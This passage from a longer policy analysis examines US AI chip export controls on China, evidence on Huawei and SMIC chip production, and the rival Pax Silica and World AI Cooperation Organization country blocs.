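The controls may also change how China divides its compute. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, and they get priority for the best Chinese ones. Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax have fewer chips to draw on. As China's total compute falls behind, its largest companies could therefore hold a larger share of it. That would raise s, but it would also shift some compute away from firms such as Moonshot that have used it best.

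### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics say the controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent, because Chinese companies that cannot rely on Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, cites Zhipu's GLM-4.5, a competitive model that could run on eight H20 chips, as proof that the restrictions had failed. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so this example is weak evidence of how many chips Zhipu needed to build GLM-4.5.

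There is better evidence that the controls have redirected demand. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls and 50% by May 2025, according to its chief executive, who wanted them relaxed. Alibaba expects to train its Qwen models increasingly on chips from its own subsidiary. Huawei has brought forward the release of its Ascend 960DT training chip by nine months, to the first quarter of 2027. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the 2022 ban also pushed Chinese laboratories towards more efficient models and shared research, which would raise e while R fell.

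Chinese chip production has still not kept up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and says the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations modelled a scenario very favourable to Huawei, with production rising from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's would grow faster.

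Limits on equipment explain much of this. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's chips, reportedly got fewer than half of them to work in 2025, while Taiwan's TSMC got 90% to work with a comparable process. Only a fifth of the HBM3 memory produced by China's CXMT is usable, and South Korean companies began shipping HBM3 in 2022. Some earlier Huawei chips also relied on TSMC, which is estimated to have made more than two million of their main components for companies secretly acting for Huawei.

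Having the chips is not always enough either. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin quotes, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

The critics' argument works better against bans on chips, which give Huawei customers, than against bans on equipment, which limit how many customers it can supply. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, as the Institute for Progress argues, American chips would add to China's total instead of replacing Huawei's. China had identified hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the broad chip controls, and it turned away H20s and H200s when Washington offered them. This suggests that the Chinese government would have protected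 its chipmakers even if the United States had kept selling.

Beijing may have refused those chips because the earlier controls had taught it not to depend on American suppliers, and nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls. But the controls fairly clearly reduce China's compute through the end of the decade, since faster growth from such a small base cannot soon replace the missing imports. Kyle Chan expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, while China gradually becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. If the race is still undecided in the 2030s, critics of the controls may turn out to be right.

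### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States has also been building a coalition. It launched Pax Silica in 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Kazakhstan. In June 2026 a wider group of 35 countries signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement".

Xi Jinping launched the rival World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* reports 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Indonesia has joined too, and Singapore is considering it. China promises members open-weight models and a say in setting AI standards.

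Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both blocs. Its AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later to sign the Chinese agreement. The country has critical minerals and cheap electricity, and its government has agreed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build data centres. Local officials say Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion there in 2025.

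The State Department has drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories that they cannot belong to both camps. The draft includes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," according to The Business Times' *‘Can’t have it both ways’*. Reuters, which saw the undated draft, could not learn when officials planned to send it or whether they would change it first. The department has already publicly taken much the same position.

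### What members contribute

The countries in these coalitions differ greatly in what they can contribute. If South Korea and Japan withhold memory and chip-making equipment, they limit China's compute more than dozens of governments that have no chips or chip factories. Most members can offer minerals, electricity, data centre sites or customers, which are useful but which a bloc can often get elsewhere.

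Minerals are the exception because China has near-monopolies over several scarce, critical ones, which it used to retaliate against American tariffs in 2025. One large new supplier could therefore be worth more to Pax Silica than many other members, which helps explain why Washington wanted Kazakhstan to join.

China's organisation adds very little compute. Suppose the other founding members together had 1% of the world's compute and let Chinese developers use all of it. China's share would rise from 15% to 16%, which equals about nine days of growth at the usual rate. Those countries are more valuable to China as customers and as voters on technical standards, so they matter more to the spread of AI than to the capability race.

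Three data-centre sites in Johor have contributed far more. ChinaTalk calculates that they hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Chinese companies rented these chips without needing Malaysia to join a bloc. Membership of Pax Silica would not necessarily prevent such deals. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy in China, thinks middlemen may now lease computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan, both members.

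Pax Silica is non-binding, so signatories have no legal obligation to restrict exports or refuse Chinese investment. Members get access to shared investment opportunities, and countries that signed only the AI Opportunity Statement have agreed to a "common purpose" and a "shared vision". The draft letter describes membership as "a commitment", but the only penalty it contains is exclusion. The threat of exclusion works only if members want something Washington can withhold, and the same was true of the allies who free rode on the United States in past wars.

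Restricting chip exports is the most obvious way a government might change the size of a bloc. The November rule lets the Commerce Department add countries to the five whose shipments need licences, and this requirement is legally binding, unlike the declaration. The threat of being added could matter a great deal to Kazakhstan, whose planned data centres depend on Nvidia. It would matter less to a country that mainly wants to run Chinese open-weight models on a modest number of chips.

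Forcing countries to choose a bloc could also make the American coalition smaller. Mari Pangestu, an Indonesian government adviser, says her country should be able to belong to both blocs and choose the best system. China is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, which would likewise give members of its organisation less reason to stay.
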